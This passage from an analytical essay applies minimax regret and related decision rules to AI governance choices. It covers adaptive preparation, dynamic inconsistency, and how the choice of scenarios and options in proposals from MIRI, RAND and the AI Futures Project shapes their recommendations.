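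An ensemble also can't supply an option that people have left out of the model. In the earlier tables, adding a verified pause or a crash programme changed the minimax-regret choice, but even 100,000 simulated futures would not reveal this if the model lacked those options. The climate researchers avoided part of this problem by calculating the best path of emissions cuts for each state of the world. AI strategies don't lie on a single scale that a computer could search, so people would have to think of them. Scenario discovery can help by showing where the existing options fail.

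A shared model could make such omissions more damaging. The 2026 proposal acknowledges that if several think tanks based their strategies on versions of the same model, their failures would become more alike. At present, if one think tank overlooks a strategy, another may have thought of it.

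## What changes when waiting and learning is an option?

In the AI table, a government picks one level of preparation now and keeps to it. It could instead prepare moderately, watch how AI develops and change course when evidence arrives. Suppose this adaptive option has payoffs of 43, 88, 70 and 0. Where preparation proves unnecessary, the adaptive option does slightly worse than moderate preparation because monitoring takes resources. Where safety depends on preparation, it does much better than moderate preparation but worse than heavy preparation, which starts earlier.

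| Regret | No transformative AI | Safe without special effort | Safe only with preparation | Doom whatever we do | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Moderate preparation | 5 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Heavy preparation | 35 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Prepare moderately, then adjust | 7 | 12 | 10 | 0 | **12** |

The adaptive option wins easily. It also makes it much less important whether the "no transformative AI" scenario is included. Deleting that scenario makes heavy preparation win if the adaptive option is unavailable. When the adaptive option is available, it wins with or without the scenario, and after the deletion its largest regret is 12, compared with 20 for heavy preparation.

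People who use probabilities also disagree less when the adaptive option is available. In the worked example at the start, someone who gave "safe only with preparation" a 50 percent chance chose heavy preparation, but now prefers the adaptive option, by 61.2 to 59. Someone who gave the scenario a 10 percent chance still prefers full speed, but only by 60 to 59.4. An analyst who omits the adaptive option therefore makes the disagreement between these two people look much larger than it is.

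The new option doesn't fix the rule's other problems. If the crash programme is also available, the adaptive option has a regret of 87 in the scenario where AI is safe anyway, and full speed is the minimax-regret choice with a maximum regret of 80.

### What the adaptive option's win rests on

The payoff of 70 assumes that a warning usually comes in time to be useful. If it comes too late and the payoff falls to 50, the adaptive option has a largest regret of 30, the same as moderate preparation, and is 2 points worse in two other scenarios. If the payoff falls below 50, the adaptive option's largest regret is higher than moderate preparation's.

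The payoff of 70 may be an average over success and failure. Suppose the payoff is 78 if the government gets a warning and acts on it in time, and 48 (the payoff from moderate preparation minus the cost of monitoring) if it doesn't. An average of 70 then implies about a 73 percent chance of timely action. Adapting would beat moderate preparation on average even if that chance were only 7 percent, so anyone willing to use probabilities has a strong case for adapting, even if warnings are unreliable.

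Without probabilities, "warning in time" and "no warning in time" become separate scenarios. The adaptive option has a regret of 32 when no warning comes in time, so minimax regret recommends moderate preparation, whose maximum regret is 30, however rarely warnings fail. False alarms could have the same effect. If one led the government to prepare heavily for decades in a century without transformative AI, the adaptive option's payoff could drop from 43 to nearly 15, for a regret of about 35.

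Assuming perfect warning, by contrast, favors waiting. A government that learned immediately, and without any loss, which scenario it was in could choose the best option for that scenario and have no regret. If learning lowered the payoff by 10 points in every scenario, the largest regret would be 10, still 20 points less than for moderate preparation.

Ordinary minimax regret also gives a government little help in deciding when to adjust, because it ignores likelihood, and most warnings make a scenario more or less likely without ruling anything out. If the government used the rule again after a worrying year, with the payoffs of the original three strategies unchanged, it would still choose moderate preparation as long as "no transformative AI" stayed on the list of scenarios. To get the payoff of 70, it needs another way to decide when to act, such as a trigger agreed in advance or a version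 of the rule that weights probability distributions.

### A plan that the rule later abandons

Even without any new evidence, a government that follows minimax regret may not carry out its own plan. Suppose the adaptive option is excluded and the verified global pause is available again, with its payoffs of 5, 40, 100 and 0. The government must decide now whether to join the pause. If it declines, it chooses among the other three strategies after the offer has lapsed.

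| Largest regret | While the pause is on offer | After the offer lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 80 |
| Moderate preparation | 50 | **30** |
| Heavy preparation | **35** | 35 |
| Verified global pause | 60 | – |

The government declines the pause because it plans to prepare heavily. When the time comes to prepare, it applies the same rule to the remaining options and prepares moderately. It has learned nothing about AI in the meantime. The only change is that the pause is no longer available, which lowers the benchmark from 100 to 80 in the scenario where safety depends on preparation.

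This is dynamic inconsistency, which means abandoning a plan while following the same rule and having no new information. The government turned down the pause in favour of heavy preparation and ends up with neither. If the adaptive option were available throughout, this would not happen in this example, because minimax regret would choose that option both before the offer lapses, when its largest regret is 30, and afterwards, when it is 12.

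This inconsistency doesn't require weak will or short-sightedness. In *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, Hayashi (2008) finds it in a decision maker who calculates perfectly, remembers everything and has stable tastes, but who cares about falling short of the best available result. Hayashi also explains why it can be hard to see from outside. Testing for it means asking, at each stage, which plan the person would pick if the choice were final. Someone who only watches the person act sees a single series of actions and can't tell whether the plan changed along the way. A government that declines a pause and then prepares moderately may look as if it had intended this all along.

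Halpern and Leung illustrate the problem with dinner. You are allergic either to MSG or to basil, but you don't know which. All the food at the Italian restaurant contains basil. At the Chinese restaurant, the stir-fry contains MSG and the plain rice is safe but dull. Once you have chosen a restaurant you can't leave. These payoffs reproduce the regrets they report:

| | Allergic to MSG | Allergic to basil | Largest regret before choosing a restaurant | Largest regret at the Chinese restaurant |
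|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese restaurant, plain rice | 0 | 0 | **5** | 3 |
| Chinese restaurant, stir-fry | −2 | 3 | 7 | **2** |
| Italian restaurant | 5 | −3 | 6 | – |

You set out for the Chinese restaurant to eat plain rice because it limits how much worse off you can be than with the Italian meal. Once you sit down, the Italian meal is no longer an option and the rice compares badly with the stir-fry, so you order the stir-fry, which you had ranked last.

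New information can arrive at the same time as options disappear, which makes the cause harder to identify. In an example from Hayashi, an investor can sell a stock now for a gain of 0, sell it after one period, or sell it after two. The price first rises by 5 or falls by 7. The plan with the smallest maximum regret is to hold the stock, keep it if the price rises and sell it if the price falls. Suppose the price falls. The investor now compares two options:

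| | The price then rises by 11 | The price then falls by 9 | Largest regret, ignoring the lost chance to sell at the start | Largest regret, counting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4 | −16 | **9** | 16 |
| Sell | −7 | −7 | 11 | **11** |

After the bad news, an investor who considers only the options still available holds the stock, although the plan was to sell. The choice changes because this investor no longer compares the results with the forgone sale at 0. An investor who still makes that comparison sells as planned after the same news.

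Hayashi proves that the conflict is general. A decision maker who looks only forward and ignores options that are no longer available can be fully consistent over time only if their choices don't depend on the menu. Minimax regret can't meet this requirement but expected value can, so in the AI example expected value would rank moderate and heavy preparation the same way after the pause lapsed.

### Ways out, and what they cost

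If the government keeps forgone options in the benchmark, and so goes on counting the pause after losing it, heavy preparation still has the smallest maximum regret and the government keeps to its plan. Halpern and Leung show that some memory of this kind is necessary. They describe two problems that look identical after the first move but have different best plans at the outset, because different options were available then. Someone who forgets those options must act the same way in both problems, and so must break one of the plans.

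The drawback is that policy depends on history. Two governments with the same evidence, budget and choices would prepare differently because one of them was once offered a pause. A government would struggle to explain to voters why an offer that expired ten years ago should determine today's safety budget. It would also need to decide how long an expired option should count. Halpern and Leung suggest giving options different weights in the calculation of regret, which could let older opportunities count for less. If the weight on regret relative to the lost pause shrinks over time, the government keeps choosing heavy preparation until the weight falls to 0.7, and then still switches to moderate preparation.

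Even with memory, Halpern and Leung's rule for weighted probability distributions can produce reversals once information arrives. Avoiding them requires a further condition on beliefs, called rectangularity. Roughly, any view about which news will arrive must be compatible with any of the views about what each piece of news would imply. Halpern and Leung note that this condition often fails in practice.

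A decision maker who expects to change course can plan backwards, working out each later choice and dropping the plans they won't follow through. The diner knows that going to the Chinese restaurant means eating stir-fry, so they compare only stir-fry and the Italian meal, and choose the Italian meal because it has the smaller maximum regret. They end up with the meal that ranked second because they don't trust themselves to carry out the best plan.

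A different administration may make a government's later decisions. If the current government foresees that declining the pause will lead to moderate preparation, it compares the pause with moderate preparation. Measured against all four original strategies, moderate preparation wins, with a largest regret of 50 against 60 for the pause. Measured only against the two plans that can be carried through, both have a largest regret of 50, so they tie. If the pause had a payoff of 41 instead of 40 where AI is safe anyway, the pause would win the second comparison. The government would then join a pause that ranks third out of the four strategies, because it doubts that its successor would prepare heavily. Hayashi measures regret only against plans that will be carried out. Halpern and Leung think that either benchmark can be justified and leave the question open.

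The government could commit to heavy preparation on the day it declines the pause by passing laws, signing contracts and funding institutions, so that a later government can't easily back out. This secures the plan it judged best, but removes the ability to respond to evidence, which is what made the adaptive option attractive. If transformative AI never arrives, the country is stuck with a payoff of 15. The commitment could make an exception for new evidence, but a later government that wanted to spend less could nearly always find some evidence to cite.

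### Adaptive proposals for AI

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* makes the most direct case for preparing now and deciding later. It starts from four assumptions: transformative AI could arrive within ten years; nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to manage it; its military uses mean it will need some government oversight; and building the institutions for that oversight takes years. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to require developers to report safety information. Governments would also protect whistleblowers, test models, help companies secure their systems against theft, and hire more experts than current rules call for. They also favor if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated condition is met.

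Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible, and they would spend public money almost without limit. In the AI table, their proposal resembles the earlier package of information measures (payoffs 48, 97, 25 and 0) plus an intention to act on the information. The government gets the 25 if it never acts. Suppose a timely response could still raise that payoff to 78. A government that does less at first then has to trust its warnings much more. The proposal beats moderate preparation only if the chance of such a response is above 47 percent, compared with 7 percent for a government that starts from moderate preparation.

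RAND's forecasting report covers the triggers themselves. Sarma and colleagues want governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them reassess their plans. One example is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They would match the evidence to the policy:

- Security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests, before its release.
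- Support for research and infrastructure should continue whatever the forecasts, because stopping and starting is expensive.
- Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, but governments must build the programmes that deliver it years earlier.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, relies less on recognising the right moment. Frelinger and Mueller argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that no country expects to gain from aggression. They advise against trying to win a race to artificial general intelligence or restricting its pace. They draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War and want to keep as many long-term options open as possible. Resilience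 is useful even if warning fails, which would raise the adaptive option's payoff in the bad case. But the strategy is mainly about conflict between states, and it may do less about an AI system that its own developers can't control.

A conditional pause goes further than these. Developers carry on until a model shows a specified dangerous ability, then stop until they can show that it is safe to continue. Supporters say that this gives researchers more time with powerful models, and that people who would never accept an immediate halt may agree not to build something demonstrably dangerous. The "pacing" proposals of 2026 are related. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability. It responds to an open letter in which over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the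 US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates two abilities that any plan to wait and learn needs. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast danger, and capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. A government with excellent tests but no power to stop anyone could see a disaster coming without being able to prevent it. Between evaluation and restraint, there must also be agreement that the time to hold back has come. If each of the three steps has an 80 percent chance of succeeding in time, all three succeed about 51 percent of the time. That is more than enough for a government that starts with moderate preparation, but barely enough for one that starts with information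 measures alone.

### Warnings that come late or go unheeded

The most obvious worry about waiting is the speed of AI progress. If METR's time horizon for public models keeps doubling at its recent pace, it will rise from 27 hours to 80, or two working weeks, in about six months. Those figures are for tasks that models complete half the time, so RAND's first trigger may be more than six months away. But *Radical Optionality* assumes that the necessary institutions take years to build. Winter and Bullock write that if governments wait for unmistakable evidence, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed." Sarma and colleagues admit that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines.

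This is a good argument for building capacity before the trigger is met, but a weaker one for doing nothing else in the meantime, because laws are subject to the same delay. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills passed by the US Congress became law in 2023.

People may also see a warning and not act. Sarma and colleagues caution against treating indicators as automatic triggers for a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers expected to remain hard for years, and no single milestone brought a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when they are crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances. Sarma and colleagues therefore see indicators as a basis for regular assessment, which is sensible but leaves the decision to the same people who did not act on earlier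 milestones.

Triggers written into law can also go out of date. *Radical Optionality* cites SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in the summer of 2024, but the governor vetoed it. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update such definitions, though this would reduce democratic control somewhat.

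Sarma and colleagues regard the automation of AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, but AI companies have reasons not to share figures on it, and outsiders would have to infer them from indirect evidence. A government could make reporting compulsory, as Winter and Bullock propose, but a company that expected a high figure to trigger restrictions would then have a reason to report a low one.

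Even with good information, people may disagree about whether it is time to act. In a summary of the essay, Bullock (2026) says he can't promise that everyone will agree on when AI has become advanced enough to make regulation a national security imperative. A reader replied that building the capacity to act and deciding when to use it are separate problems, and that the second is harder.

People already disagree about whether the evidence justifies stopping. Dario Amodei, who runs one of the AI companies, adapted his view during 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the events of a few months convinced him that investing in safety was not enough, and that companies must also slow the improvement of their models so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. But he still opposes a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*,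 quotes his assurance that AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." Lifland thinks AI research should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Both have seen years of evidence about AI, but only Lifland thinks the condition for stopping has been met. Outsiders also have no way to check a promise to stop that depends on a change of belief.

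### When waiting can't be undone

An adaptive strategy assumes that the options will still exist when the government wants them, but some won't. *Radical Optionality* stresses the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system. A company that discovers a dangerous ability before release can hold the model back, but that choice is gone if a foreign power has already copied the weights. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. If so, a government that waits for clear danger before it starts negotiating may not leave enough time to reach one.

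Acting early can close options too. Winter and Bullock warn that regulations are harder to undo than people expect, so a government that regulates heavily at the start may struggle to relax the rules if the danger fades. They raise the same concern about deregulation. A 2025 proposal would have stopped American states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal rules. Congress would have found it hard to reverse, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Whether a policy keeps options open therefore depends on which options people want to keep. A pause preserves the choice of whether to build advanced AI, but people who die during it lose any benefit the technology would have brought them.

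The AI table can include the loss from waiting if the analyst specifies how it grows. Suppose that where safety depends on preparation, delaying the move to heavy preparation lowers the payoff by 2 points in the first year, and that the yearly loss doubles each year after that because AI development is speeding up. After three years the adaptive option has lost 14 points, so its payoff is 66 and it still comfortably beats moderate preparation. In the fourth year it loses another 16 points, which brings its payoff down to 50 and eliminates its advantage.

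## Can advocates pick scenarios and options to get the answer they want?

With at most one addition or deletion, an advocate can make any of the three strategies in the AI table win. By Lemma 1, an advocate can make almost any favoured strategy win by adding a suitable option. AI policy documents rarely contain payoff tables, but many describe some futures and some courses of action, find fault with every course but one, and recommend that one. Leaving out a future or a course of action can then matter as much as it does in a table.

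### MIRI's four trajectories

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Technical Governance Team considers four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. Countries could build an off switch and then halt development. The United States could run a national project to reach superintelligence first. Governments could keep regulating lightly, or countries could hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The team rates the risk of four kinds of catastrophe under each:

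| Risk | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Middle |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Middle | Middle |
| Threat of sabotage | Middle | Low | High | Middle |

The halt has the lowest rating in every column, sometimes tied, so it dominates the other three options. Choosing it on these ratings doesn't require a decision rule.

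All four columns are harms that a halt is meant to prevent. The MIRI team mentions slower benefits as a drawback of halting but doesn't include a column for them. Suppose we score low, middle and high as 0, 1 and 2, and add a column for benefits lost if AI would have been safe anyway. If the halt scores 2 in that column, light touch 0 and the others 1, every trajectory has a largest regret of 2 and all four tie. If the halt scores only 1, it wins again. MIRI could fairly reply that delayed benefits don't belong on the same scale as extinction.

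The team places this emphasis because it believes loss of control is "the default outcome of near-term" superintelligence. It also rejects each alternative. It argues that a national project would race to build systems that nobody can steer, and would alarm rivals. Light regulation would let dangerous models spread, and biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against. Sabotage works only while countries can see and reach each other's projects. The team acknowledges that it may have misrepresented other people's plans and asks for corrections.

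### The same options with a different winner

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues consider nearly the same four options but prefer the one based on sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that any country that bids for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable its projects, so none will try. They reject a moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would ban, and countries could not check that their rivals had stopped.

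MIRI includes this option and rates its risk of war as high, so neither side gets its answer by leaving out the option the other prefers. The two sides disagree about what each option would lead to, which in a regret table is a disagreement about payoffs. Agreeing on the lists of scenarios and options in advance would not settle it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, one of the sources for MIRI's national project, argue that the United States must stay ahead of China because superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner considers an international safety treaty unrealistic, since a country that broke it could quickly pull ahead. As with the verified pause, the dispute is over whether to include the treaty as an option, and someone who leaves it out no longer has to explain why racing is better.

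### *AI 2027* and its sequel

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) tells a story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In one ending companies keep racing, and in the other they slow down and humans stay in control. The project describes the story as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and says it aimed for accurate prediction. It first wrote the racing ending, which it considered more plausible, and then a more hopeful alternative.

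Neither ending covers a future in which progress stalls. When the endings divide, a last-minute treaty with China seems "extreme and unlikely", although both endings later include a deal between the United States and China. The group explained in a later note that 2027, the year in the title, was their single most likely year for advanced AI when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. A reader who takes the story as the group's central forecast will therefore expect advanced AI sooner than the group did.

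More worried critics complain instead that the hopeful ending is unrealistic. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post on MIRI's website, calls the racing ending the only realistic one and says the other contains "wildly optimistic miracles." It still calls the hopeful ending a worthwhile exercise, provided that readers know what it is.

The group's 2026 sequel, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is openly a recommendation. Under its Plan A, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises Eli Lifland's estimates of how Plan A and its rivals would turn out if the United States attempted them from early 2029:

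| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: Sabotage China and use the lead for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: Domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: Race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: Indefinite halt | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not listed separately |

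Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Two omissions could matter. Lifland gives no estimate for Plan S, which is close to what MIRI recommends, and MIRI's list has no separate trajectory for a slowdown in which companies keep training more capable models under inspection. Lifland and MIRI are close allies on many questions, but neither has scored the other's preferred plan against its own.

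The authors do explain why they prefer Plan A to a halt. According to hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, they expect any treaty to collapse eventually, as the START nuclear treaties did after about thirty years, and would rather use the time to develop AI under good conditions than face a chaotic race later. They remain sympathetic to Plan S and think the choice may depend on how long a deal with China would last.

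The other omission is a future in which AI develops slowly. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, comments in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that if AI brings only a few modest innovations in the 2040s, "none of this really matters". A reader objected that *AI as Normal Technology* would recommend quite different preparations for such a future, but more or less accepted that mishandling it would be less bad than mishandling superintelligence. Minimax regret would still need a payoff for Plan A in that future, because heavy preparation loses in the AI table on account of the equivalent column.

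### Arguments against new regulation

The investor Marc Andreessen describes the spread of AI as "far from a risk that we should fear". The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested the passage containing that phrase on American voters, and about 32 percent agreed with it and 31 percent disagreed. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

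Cruz's sentence offers only two options, although a government could also choose measures that would slow companies very little, such as tests and incident reports. It also mentions the danger that China wins but not the danger that the winner loses control of its AI. Leaving out that second danger has the same effect as deleting "safe only with preparation" from the AI table, which makes every safety measure look like a waste.

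Leaving out the scenario in which AI decides to kill humanity can be a considered judgement. Andreessen argued in 2023 that the idea is a category error, because AI has no wants. Someone who believes this has no reason to list the scenario. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critical study of the arms-race argument, focuses on its political effects. The argument discourages ambitious regulation in the United States and helps reduce international initiatives to statements of principle.

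### Is a slanted list manipulation?

People naturally list the futures they find plausible and leave out options they think are bad, so an honest advocate and a manipulative one could publish the same list. Stronger evidence of manipulation would be that an advocate knowingly left out a scenario or option that would have reversed the recommendation, or changed the list after seeing the result. Readers can seldom learn either from the finished document.

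*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) is more suspicious. It describes predictions of artificial general intelligence as "sociotechnical fictions", imagined futures that people mistake for technical knowledge. It argues that these predictions attract investment, make regulation look obsolete and make private companies seem best placed to guide the technology. This may describe some investors well, but it fits MIRI and the AI Futures Project poorly, since they use similar predictions to argue for strict international controls.

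The AI Futures Project has also done things that a manipulator would probably avoid. It promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In *AI 2027* a single American company dominates the race, but in 2026 the group published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a version with three closely matched companies.

### Does framing change what people support?

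Several studies show that the way people describe AI or the future affects opinions. In the experiment closest to this question, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidising AI adoption.

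Stories may work better when they are personal. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants and an AI system wrote stories together about the participant's own life under different policy futures. Compared with a standard written scenario, this made the risks feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations in the two policy areas tested, neither of which was AI policy. The effect on policy support was less consistent. Support rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite cybersecurity but only 0.16 for science funding, and the effect on science funding was not significant when compared with unrelated writing.

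Wording affects polls on AI too, but it may not change which side has more support. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) covers a survey of 1,007 likely American voters. Support for oversight of advanced AI ranged from 78 percent under the most favourable framing to 59 percent under the least, and supporters outnumbered opponents by at least five to two under every framing. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how focus groups reacted to messages about AI risk. The most persuasive account began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covered the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with future catastrophe. That is useful to campaigners, but focus groups are too small to show how much opinion would change.

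There is less evidence about policymakers. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested different ways of presenting AI to US state legislators, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories were as persuasive as expert information. *AI 2027* has millions of readers, including Vice President JD Vance (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), and its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. But nobody has measured whether the story changed a policymaker's decision.

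Experts are also susceptible to how a question is asked. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers' estimated arrival dates for advanced AI can shift by 10 to 15 years as a result, even when the definition stays the same. Analysts often rely on those estimates to decide which futures are worth listing.

None of these experiments tested whether changing the listed futures or options changes the AI policy people choose. An experiment could do this by giving one group of officials the AI table with the "no transformative AI" future and another group the table without it, then asking each group for a recommendation.

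### Median regret

Anderson and Zachary suggest that planners worried about manipulation could measure regret against the median option in each scenario, because one extreme option barely changes the median. The next table shows each strategy's largest shortfall from the median payoff for the original menu and after three kinds of additions to it.

| Largest shortfall from the median | Original menu | Adding the crash programme | Adding two near-copies of full speed | Adding two near-copies of heavy preparation |
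|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50 | 25 | **0** | 80 |
| Moderate preparation | **0** | **5** | 10 | 30 |
| Heavy preparation | 30 | 32.5 | 35 | **0** |

Under median regret, the crash programme no longer changes the winner, and wouldn't even if an advocate raised its payoff in the safe scenario from 175 to a million. But an advocate could still change the result by adding near-copies of a favoured option. For example, an advocate of full speed could list "full speed with tax credits" and "full speed with government loans" as separate options with the same payoffs. Three of the five options would then be nearly identical, so they would set the median in every scenario and full speed would have no shortfall anywhere. An advocate of heavy preparation could do the same. This doesn't work under ordinary minimax regret, because copying an option doesn't change the benchmark.

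Median regret can also fail when planners choose which projects to build. If project costs are additive and every combination of projects is available, the median cost in each scenario equals the mean. Anderson and Zachary give an example in which the planner builds none of three projects, but would build the first two if the third were unavailable. No planning body appears to have adopted median regret, so its record in practice is unknown.

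### Fixing the lists first

Another safeguard is to publish the scenarios and options before anyone estimates payoffs. Social scientists do something similar when they register an experiment's design in advance, as Brodeur and colleagues did. Nobody appears to have published scenarios and options in advance for a regret analysis of AI strategy.

The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* come closest to guarding against a biased choice. The Centre consulted outside experts and published a record of how it built the list, so readers can check the reasons for each scenario, although this does not prevent bias.

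Fixing the lists of scenarios and options before the analysis would stop an analyst from adding the crash programme after seeing moderate preparation win. It would not stop someone who could guess the result beforehand, and it is easy to guess that a crash programme would do extremely well if AI turned out to be safe. It would also exclude good options proposed late, such as preparing moderately and then adjusting. A better rule would allow late additions but require the analyst to publish the recommendation with and without them.

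### Letting opponents add entries

MIRI and the AI Futures Project have both invited critics to respond, and Alexander challenges opponents of Plan A to say what they would do instead. These invitations produce separate documents, and a stronger test would be to let critics add scenarios and options to the same regret table and then recalculate the result. Sarma and colleagues recommend a related check, in which independent groups challenge the assumptions of influential AI forecasting models and publish how sensitive the results are to them.

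Suppose the accelerationists add the crash programme to the AI table and MIRI's supporters add the verified pause. The largest regrets become 85 for moderate preparation, 95 for heavy preparation and 100 for full speed, so moderate preparation wins again. But if the accelerationists claim that the crash programme would be worth 195 rather than 175 in the safe scenario, full speed wins. Each side can therefore gain by exaggerating, and somebody neutral has to judge whether an added option is feasible and its payoff believable.

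The AI Futures Project's method for testing proposals could help judge whether an option is feasible. In "scenario scrutiny", which Kokotajlo discussed on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the people proposing a policy write out in detail how it might work in practice. The group thinks most AI policy proposals fail this test. But writers can still make the test easier for a plan they favour. Alexander says that in Plan A's story the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave as one would expect. In Plan C's story, a deal with China fails because the United States won't admit Chinese inspectors. The authors are open about this, and their low odds for Plan A reflect it, but a reader who compares only the stories is comparing a plan carried out by a wise government with one carried out by an ordinary government.

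### Publishing what would change the verdict

An analyst can also publish the results of removing each scenario and each option in turn. This safeguard has the best track record, because the eleven pages of checks in National Grid's 2017 report served a similar purpose.

An advocate of moderate preparation could evade the test by splitting "no transformative AI" into two scenarios with the same payoffs, because deleting either one would leave the advice unchanged. Deleting similar scenarios together would expose this.

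Deletions also can't reveal an option that nobody listed. For that, the analyst can publish how good a missing option would have to be to overturn the result. In the AI table, a new option that raises only one benchmark could displace moderate preparation if its payoff were above:

- 125 if transformative AI never arrives;
- 170 if AI is safe without special effort;
- 85 if safety depends on preparation.

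In the doom scenario, a payoff above 35 could make moderate and heavy preparation tie. Critics would then know what they had to show. For example, someone who thinks a verified pause should be an option would need to argue that it is feasible and that, when safety depends on preparation, it is worth more than 85, only 5 points above heavy preparation.
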